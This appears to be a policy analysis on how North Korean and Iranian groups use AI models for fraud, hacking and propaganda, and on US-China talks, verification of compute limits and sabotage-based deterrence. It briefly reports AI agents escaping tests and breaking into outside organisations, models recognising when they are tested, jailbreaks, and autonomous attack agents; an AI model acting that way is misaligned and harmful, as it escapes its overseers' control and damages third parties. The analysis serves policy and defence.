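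North Korea reportedly became more interested in military AI, and in working with China on it, after the American airstrikes on Iran. Kim Sang-bae thinks the war showed how useful China's civilian technology, including AI, drones and satellites, could be to an army.

### North Korean job applicants and thieves

North Korea places IT workers in foreign companies under false names and takes much of their pay. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that some of these workers were using Claude to get and keep jobs at large American technology companies. They seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. In November 2026, Google was still seeing North Korean workers use AI to write CVs and sound authentic in interviews, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

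North Korean hackers also pose as recruiters. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report on how attackers use AI, describes one such group, UNC2970, which targets the defence industry. The group used Google's Gemini to research companies, technical job roles and salaries, which helped it invent believable job offers. A real recruiter might ask the same questions, so a model that refused to answer them would be useless to many honest customers.

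Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that a third group, APT45, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to an AI model, which Google didn't name, to analyse published software flaws and check whether attacks on them worked. Microsoft calls APT45 Onyx Sleet. According to Kim Sang-bae, Microsoft reported in October that Onyx Sleet and another North Korean group had used ARTEX in attacks. ARTEX is free software that manages a team of AI agents, which scan a target, break in and adjust their tactics to what they find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX in November, and that its many victims include South Korean financial institutions. Other attackers also use ARTEX, so not all of those victims can be attributed to North Korea.

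In one of the attacks on cryptocurrency companies, a developer's AI tool may have helped to add harmful code to a program. SC Media's *Illicit AI-assisted commit-linked npm dependency compromises crypto wallets* describes a North Korean campaign that published a harmful software package disguised as a validation tool. In February 2026 someone added the package to an automated trading program through a code change that listed Claude Opus as co-author. The listing indicates that someone used Claude for the change, but not that Claude recognised the package as harmful.

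In the second case, a suspected North Korean group that Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE posed as recruiters to approach staff at cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. The fake recruiters' photographs carried SynthID, a hidden watermark that Google developed to identify AI-generated images. The hackers invited their targets to a fake online meeting and got them to run a "diagnostic" script, which let the hackers in. They then changed a settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so that starting it would automatically download a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continued access.

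Claude could not have prevented that last step by refusing, because the hackers never sent the model a request. They used a feature that runs commands when the tool starts. Anthropic could use ordinary software security measures to make such commands harder to add unnoticed.

North Korea was very good at stealing cryptocurrency before it had much help from AI. Investigators blame its hackers for taking about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. Kim Sang-bae cites an attack on Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, as a sign of North Korea's strength, but he doesn't show that the attack involved AI.

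### Iranian spies and propagandists

Google's most detailed evidence on Iran concerns APT42, also called CALANQUE ION, which probably works for the Revolutionary Guards. Its members used Gemini to find official email addresses and look for plausible reasons to contact people. They also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario likely to get a reply. They used it to translate, to explain foreign phrases, and to help write and debug malicious software.

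By September 2026 APT42 was also trying to work out how software checks its licences, in order to get round companies' defences, according to Ynet, an Israeli news site. However, IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen*, a German account of the same Google report, lists mostly familiar uses, such as searching public sources and writing phishing messages in local languages. In November Ynet reported that the group was still using language models to gather intelligence and deceive people.

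OpenAI had described similar activity in October 2024, when it said that CyberAv3ngers, another group linked to the Revolutionary Guards, had used ChatGPT to research industrial control systems of the kind that run water plants. OpenAI judged that the group could have found the same information with ordinary tools. That judgment was about the models of 2024, which were much worse at hacking than today's.

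Iranian propagandists have become more skilled at using AI. In 2026 they asked language models to write detailed instructions for image generators, specifying studio lighting, camera angles and skin texture, so that invented people on social media would look real. They also had models write as energy-market analysts or experts in psychological warfare. But Google said in February and again in May that AI had produced no breakthrough for influence campaigns by Iran or anyone else, and that it hadn't found the content they made with Gemini in circulation. Most posts from an Iranian operation that OpenAI banned in August 2024 had received few or no likes or comments.

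### New ability or more speed?

| Who | What they used AI for | Model | What AI added |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean IT workers | CVs, interviews, daily coding work | Claude, in Anthropic's 2025 report | An ability some of them lacked |
| UNC2970 (North Korea) | Research on defence companies and jobs | Gemini | Speed |
| APT45 (North Korea) | Analysing known flaws, testing attacks | Not named | A scale that is hard to reach by hand |
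| APT42 (Iran) | Choosing and deceiving targets, writing code | Gemini and others | Speed and better foreign-language text |
| Iranian propagandists | Fake people, articles and images | Gemini and others | More convincing material, no known gain in influence |

North Korea's IT workers are the clearest case of a new ability. The country already had skilled programmers working abroad, but with AI, unskilled people can do the job too. It can therefore send more workers, which brings in more money and gives it access to more companies.

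AI can speed up an attacker's work enough to give it something close to a new ability, as the North Korean group APT45 shows. Google thought the group's collection of attacks would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance". Suppose the group made 5,000 checks and a specialist needed half an hour for each. That would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. More specialists could share the work, but North Korea has a limited number of them and other uses for their time.

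Faster attacks can also reach companies that would otherwise have been safe. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said in November that most attackers were still going after known flaws, just much faster and on a larger scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. A company that takes two weeks to install a fix is safe if attackers need three weeks to build an attack from it. If AI cuts the attackers' time to a day, the company is exposed for 13 days. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox suggest that an open-weight model can already do this.

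Google has reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI helps attackers. It sells security products, so it benefits if customers fear attackers who use AI. It also runs Gemini, and would rather not report that Gemini gave a hostile government something new. Its findings are much stronger on what people typed into Gemini than on whether the answers made an attack succeed.

These judgments may also soon be out of date. In September 2026 Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Ten weeks later Google reported a system that found flaws in web applications, wrote attacks and launched them without human involvement. Comments in its files were in Russian, and nothing linked it to Iran or North Korea. But both countries could use similar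 software, much of which is free.

### Do they switch to open-weight models when blocked?

The clearest case of a group switching to open-weight models is linked to China. The group broke into North American research institutions, then installed the models on their cloud computers to get round the blocks on commercial services. Google has reported nothing comparable from Iran or North Korea.

Google said in February 2026 that it had disabled APT42's accounts, but by September the group seems to have been using Gemini again, alongside other models. New accounts are apparently easy to get, since some attackers use software that registers them automatically, and underground shops resell access to leading models for between 10 cents and $25 per million tokens. Google considers the cost of good models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers, but cost is more likely to stop a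 small criminal gang than a government that can steal $1.5 billion.

This evidence is lopsided, however, because a company sees only what happens on its own service. If APT42 ran Qwen on a computer in Tehran, neither Alibaba nor Google would receive a record of it. Outsiders would learn of it only through a mistake, a defector or traces in the code. Investigators found the autonomous system described above because its operator had left a server exposed. The system was connected to several leading models and to local ones, which suggests that attackers can use both.

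North Korea can probably run its own models. If Kim Il Sung University adapted an open-weight model for its chatbot, government hackers could do the same, and they would have no reason to publicize it. The use of ARTEX doesn't show whether hackers are running open models, because free software for managing agents can be used with a commercial model. The reports show that both countries' hackers still find closed models worth the effort, but not how much they use open ones.

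### Which guardrails still reach them?

Refusals offer little protection against much of what these groups do. Translating a letter, polishing a CV or listing salaries at a defence company is usually harmless. A year-old open-weight model can also do these tasks well enough, so even if another model refused every such request from these groups, they could use that one instead.

The developer of a closed model can look at how an account behaves over time. One question about a published security flaw is normal, but thousands of nearly identical ones may not be. Banning the account slows the group down, and the company can warn the targets, which it couldn't do if the model ran on someone else's computer. Google acknowledged in 2025 that there are "no direct mitigations" to stop attackers from developing their own AI tools.

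Refusals matter more for building attacks, but a hacker needs only one capable model that complies. A North Korean group whose requests American models refused in 2025 could have switched, with some loss of quality, to DeepSeek's models, which CAISI found much easier to jailbreak. Iran and North Korea therefore benefit whenever a developer in another country leaves out a safeguard, even though they took no part in the race that may have led to the omission. They benefit more when the gap between the strictest developers' models and the best permissive one is small, and for hacking that gap is a matter of months.

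Once a model is running in Pyongyang or Tehran, leaving out a dangerous ability is a better safeguard than training the model to refuse. By reducing the hacking skills of their latest open models, Moonshot and Tencent probably limited North Korea's use of those models more than any terms of use could. Companies that might be targets can also protect themselves, whichever model the attacker uses. For example, an employer that meets new remote staff in person and checks their identity makes it much harder for a North Korean worker to get a job there, even with a good CV.

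## Can rivals agree on guardrails while they compete?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither promised to slow down or accepted a limit that the other could check. A stronger agreement would require each side to know how many AI chips the other has and what those chips are computing. Most tools for finding this out are still designs or prototypes.

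### What the two governments say they agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss military AI. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had helped prepare for the meeting. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, recalls those exchanges as disappointing. He says the American experts wanted to discuss safety, while the Chinese wanted to discuss export controls (Tech Times, *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks*, 2026).

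Trump and Xi then met three times in 2026, and the two governments described the results differently.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The official fact sheet doesn't mention AI, but Trump told reporters the leaders had discussed working together on "guardrails" | The leaders agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for SI incidents | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents |
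| Shenzhen, November | Bessent said on television that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions | The two countries should coordinate to prevent AI's security risks and keep it under human control |

In May the Americans seem to have treated AI as a side issue. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit covers beef and poultry but not AI. Four days after Trump's remark, a Chinese spokesman announced a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent had spoken of something narrower, a "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*.

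The September accounts are the most reliable because they nearly match. The American text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's list in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) differ mainly over the name. Trump claimed that Xi liked the term "super intelligence", but Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Neither text defines an incident or gives a date for opening the channel.

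The two leaders also publicly disagreed about the purpose of the talks. That week Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Hours later Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain "always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

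Xi's phrase committed him to nothing specific, and it suits a government that is seeking other countries' support. Roytburg reports that China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Beijing also wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump has ruled that out, so for now any agreement will probably have to be between the United States and China.

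Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents. He didn't say that either country would slow down or hold back a model that failed a test.

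After the Shenzhen meeting nine days later, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a much bigger result. But the phrase "minimum guardrails" is in neither the Xinhua account carried by Global Times (2026) nor Bessent's remarks to CNBC, and BigGo Finance doesn't specify the guardrails. Washington hadn't yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* described the meeting. "Minimum guardrails" is probably a loose summary of the promise to coordinate.

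It is also unclear whether experts held the exchange promised for November. The Korea Times had taken the promise to mean the leaders' own meeting. That meeting lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). It also had to cover trade, Taiwan and the new American chip rule, so it can't have included much about testing methods. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

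### Two promises about human control

Bessent's statement about military AI covers more than an earlier one by Biden and Xi, but Beijing has done less to confirm it. After the two presidents met in Lima in November 2024, both governments published the same commitment to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Rediff (2026), Bessent's version would put humans in "any military decisions that SI makes" and stop AI from acting alone in "major military actions", but the Chinese summary does not mention military action.

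The 2024 promise was easy to make because no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake, and its scope is clear. It is not clear what counts as "major military actions", since neither side has said whether the phrase covers a swarm of drones or an air defence system that fires by itself. Directive 3000.09 allows American autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. Unless Washington plans to change that rule, it must think at least some of these weapons fall outside "major military actions".

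Human involvement can also mean very little in practice. An officer who has to approve 500 targets in an hour has about seven seconds for each. A foreign government would see the strikes but not how the officer made the decisions, so it couldn't tell whether the promise was being meaningfully kept. It couldn't verify the nuclear promise either, though each side has strong reasons of its own to keep that one.

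### Can the incident channel work?

If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese port, Beijing might think the US military had done it. A quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation, if Beijing believed it. This is the best argument for the channel, and the scenario has become more realistic since OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside organisations.

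But the American government can only pass on what it knows. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese port, the American government could have spent that week honestly denying any involvement. Even after OpenAI worked it out, the government might not have heard immediately, because federal law puts no general duty on companies to report such incidents.

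The Chinese government may learn more from its companies, because they must report serious cybersecurity incidents to it, but it is less used to sharing such information with others. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritised it.

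Both sides also have reasons to keep quiet. A warning reveals to a rival what a secret model can do and how its owner lost control of it. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem and agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk starting a war. A specific duty to notify leaves less room for excuses than a general channel. An AI agreement could require each country to warn the other within 24 hours of a company or agency learning that its system had entered computers in the other country without permission.

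CAISI, the American AI testing centre, would be the natural partner for exchanging test methods with China, but its reported budget is $15 million. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, that pays for 60 people and leaves nothing for computing power. Those people would have to test American models for the voluntary reviews, test Chinese ones, and now help judge foreign incidents. The National Security Agency has far more money and staff, but Beijing is unlikely to discuss its weaknesses with an American spy agency.

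American and Chinese testers could still learn from each other without handing over anything dangerous. For example, they could compare ways to detect when a model recognises that it is being tested, which is now a problem in both countries. They would need to keep their questions about weapons secret, because some contain dangerous information and developers could train their models on them. A Chinese laboratory that adopted better tests would make its models safer for Americans too, whatever its reasons.

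### Which promises need no checking?

Some guardrails are worth keeping even if the rival drops its own. Suppose a country loses 1 unit by stopping its models from helping terrorists, but prevents 3 units of damage at home and 3 abroad. Each country has a net gain of 2 units even if it acts alone, so neither needs to inspect the other. Bessent's suggested topics for the dialogue mostly involve guardrails of this kind. According to Yeni Şafak, they include agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors.

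A slowdown is harder. Say it costs a country 5 units and again prevents 3 units of damage in each country:

| | The other country slows down | The other country doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **You slow down** | +1 | −2 |
| **You don't** | +3 | 0 |

Both rivals would be better off slowing down together than racing, but each does best if only the other slows down. If each expects the other to cheat, neither will slow down. The numbers are invented, and a government that feared a disaster enough would slow down alone. If the benefit at home were 6 instead of 3, a government would do better by slowing down first, whatever its rival did.

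At the UN Security Council in September, Amodei proposed starting with easy agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments and build a global alert system, according to Roytburg. That order makes sense, though open-weight models complicate even the first step. If a Chinese company releases the weights of a model that can help make a pathogen, the Chinese government can't keep its commitment afterwards, even if it made it sincerely.

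Some of the pressure for the harder kind of agreement has come from inside the industry. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, AI company employees and other safety experts signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter in favour of controlling the speed of frontier development. OpenAI and Amodei took up the idea of "pacing" in the following weeks, and Amodei also wanted countries to cooperate on it.

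David Sacks, one of Trump's main advisers on AI, says China has already rejected a slowdown. He also thinks nobody could check a promise to slow down. He told Fox News that Washington could verify some of what Moscow did during the Cold War, but with AI "we don't have trust and we can't verify", as reported in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

### How could each side check the other?

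Suppose both governments agreed that nobody would start a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations until independent testers had approved the developer's last model. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Finishing such a run in 90 days would therefore take

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips.

Inspectors would have to be confident that no group of chips this large was doing secret work.

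Inspectors would begin by counting chips. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record serial numbers there and follow the chips to data centres. The current count is imprecise. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of the computing power smuggled into China differ by the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s, enough for about 40 secret training runs at once. Inspectors would also need access to Huawei's suppliers, which Beijing has never offered.

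Satellites can help find large data centres, because these sites need buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. But 32,000 H100s, with their servers and cooling, would draw only about 45 megawatts, less than 5% of what the largest AI sites use. A data centre training a forbidden model also looks the same from above as one answering customers' questions.

**Inspecting data centres** would show whether the declared chips were there and how they were connected. Training a large model requires fast links between thousands of chips, while running a trained model for customers needs only much smaller groups. Inspectors could limit or monitor the links between groups so that an operator could not secretly combine them for a large training run.

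To **verify a training run**, inspectors would need a record of it. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, described one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they are working on.
2. The developer keeps a log of the training, including the data and the weights at various stages.
3. Inspectors pick some chips at random and collect their fingerprints.
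4. They repeat short stretches of the logged training and check that the results match the fingerprints.

Inspectors wouldn't have to examine many chips. If a country declared a million chips and used 32,000 of them for a secret run, a random check of 100 would include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − 0.032)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 96%.

That works only for chips on the list. If the 32,000 were smuggled and never declared, the probability would be zero however many other chips the inspectors checked, so the counting has to come first.

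*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) concludes that countries could eventually combine six largely independent methods to check compliance. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. If one method failed, another might still catch a violation. But the paper finds that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them.

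| Method | What exists in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Sales and export licence records | Smuggled chips, and a shared count of Chinese production |
| Watching from outside | Satellite images, estimates of power use | Any way to see what the chips compute |
| Inspecting data centres | Companies' own security and monitoring | An agreement to let the other side's inspectors in |
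| Verifying training runs | Research designs and small experiments | Chips and logs that both governments trust |
| Hearing from employees | Legal protection for whistleblowers in California | Safe ways for staff in both countries to report to inspectors |

Sacks is therefore right that rivals can't verify limits today, but verification may become possible. Governments could pay for the missing research now, before they agree on any limit. Money won't remove the problem of confidentiality, however. A monitor good enough to prove what a company is training could also leak the company's weights or methods to a rival, and companies in both countries would object. Inspectors would need equipment that reveals only whether a training run is allowed, and each side would have to believe that the other hadn't tampered with it.

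A limit based on computing power would also go out of date as developers learned to build more capable models with less computing. A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations wouldn't have covered Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, although it outscored Grok 3. The two governments could lower the limit every year, but then inspectors would have to watch more data centres, including smaller ones.

### Does Cold War arms control offer a model?

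The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed to their first limits on strategic missiles in 1972. They did both while distrusting each other and backing opposite sides in Vietnam. This part of the comparison is useful because it shows that rivals can agree on limits while they compete.

The United States and the Soviet Union chose what to limit partly by what they could verify. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but didn't limit warheads, which satellites couldn't count. It also forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites. Later, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each country stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other.

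AI chips are a bit like missile launchers, since they are physical objects that only a few factories can make. A trained model is a file, so an agreement could limit the training of new models far more easily than the possession of existing ones.

The 1972 convention banning biological weapons is a less encouraging precedent but in some ways a closer one, because laboratories use the same equipment for vaccines as for weapons, much as data centres use the same chips for permitted and forbidden models. The convention did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it.

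AI could also improve a lot while diplomats negotiate. The talks that produced the 1972 missile limits took 30 months. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the best models would improve by 35 points in that time, more than the difference between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro. A limit on training would also affect some of the most valuable companies in the world. The freeze on missile launchers didn't take customers away from any company, because missiles weren't commercial products.

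The biggest difference may be that the United States is ahead in AI. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, so a freeze didn't obviously leave either behind. A freeze on AI now would preserve the American lead, which gives Beijing a reason to refuse. Washington would have a reason to refuse a deal that let China catch up first. Although the American lead makes equal limits harder for China to accept, it may make Americans more willing to talk. In May, Bessent said that the United States could hold AI talks "because we are in the lead", according to Tech Times.

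The two countries could avoid this problem by agreeing on conditions instead of quantities. Both could require the same safety tests before a developer trains a more capable model, whichever country is ahead. The leader would have to pass each test first, and the follower would have to pass it a few months later.

### Could threats replace an agreement?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a form of restraint that needs no treaty. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work. They argue that if a country tried to build an AI that could dominate a rival great power, the rival would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every country expects this, none gains from trying. The paper calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual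 assured destruction.

In "Superintelligence Strategy", a country trying to stop a rival's AI project would begin with spying and then try covert sabotage, such as hacking a training run to make the model worse. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre or its power supply, first with cyberattacks and finally with missiles. The paper recommends that governments make these steps known in advance and build data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. It argues that countries can already deter each other this way, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend.

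The main objection is that nobody knows when to strike. Suppose that a rival's victory would cost a country 100 units, an attack would have a 50% chance of preventing it, and the retaliation would cost 20. The country gains from attacking if it puts the chance that the rival's project leads to domination above

20 ÷ (0.5 × 100) = 40%.

Any estimate of that chance is a guess about the future of a secret project, and the missile gap showed how wrong such guesses can be. A similar mistake under this system could lead to an attack on a project that threatened nobody. Mutual assured destruction leaves more room for error because a country can wait until the other side has attacked and still retaliate, whereas under this system it has to act first.

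Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. A developer whose data centre burns down can restart from a copy of the model's weights on any other large group of chips. To stop a project for good, the attacker would have to keep destroying data centres in a country with nuclear weapons, and a threat to do that isn't very believable.

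Fear of sabotage would probably also make both countries hide and scatter their data centres, depriving inspectors of much of what they need. The authors would answer that their system makes spying and openness more valuable, since each side wants to show that its projects are harmless. That could happen between governments that expect to be believed. But a country that discloses the location of its chips also gives its rival a list of targets, so before letting inspectors in, it would want the rival to promise not to attack those sites.
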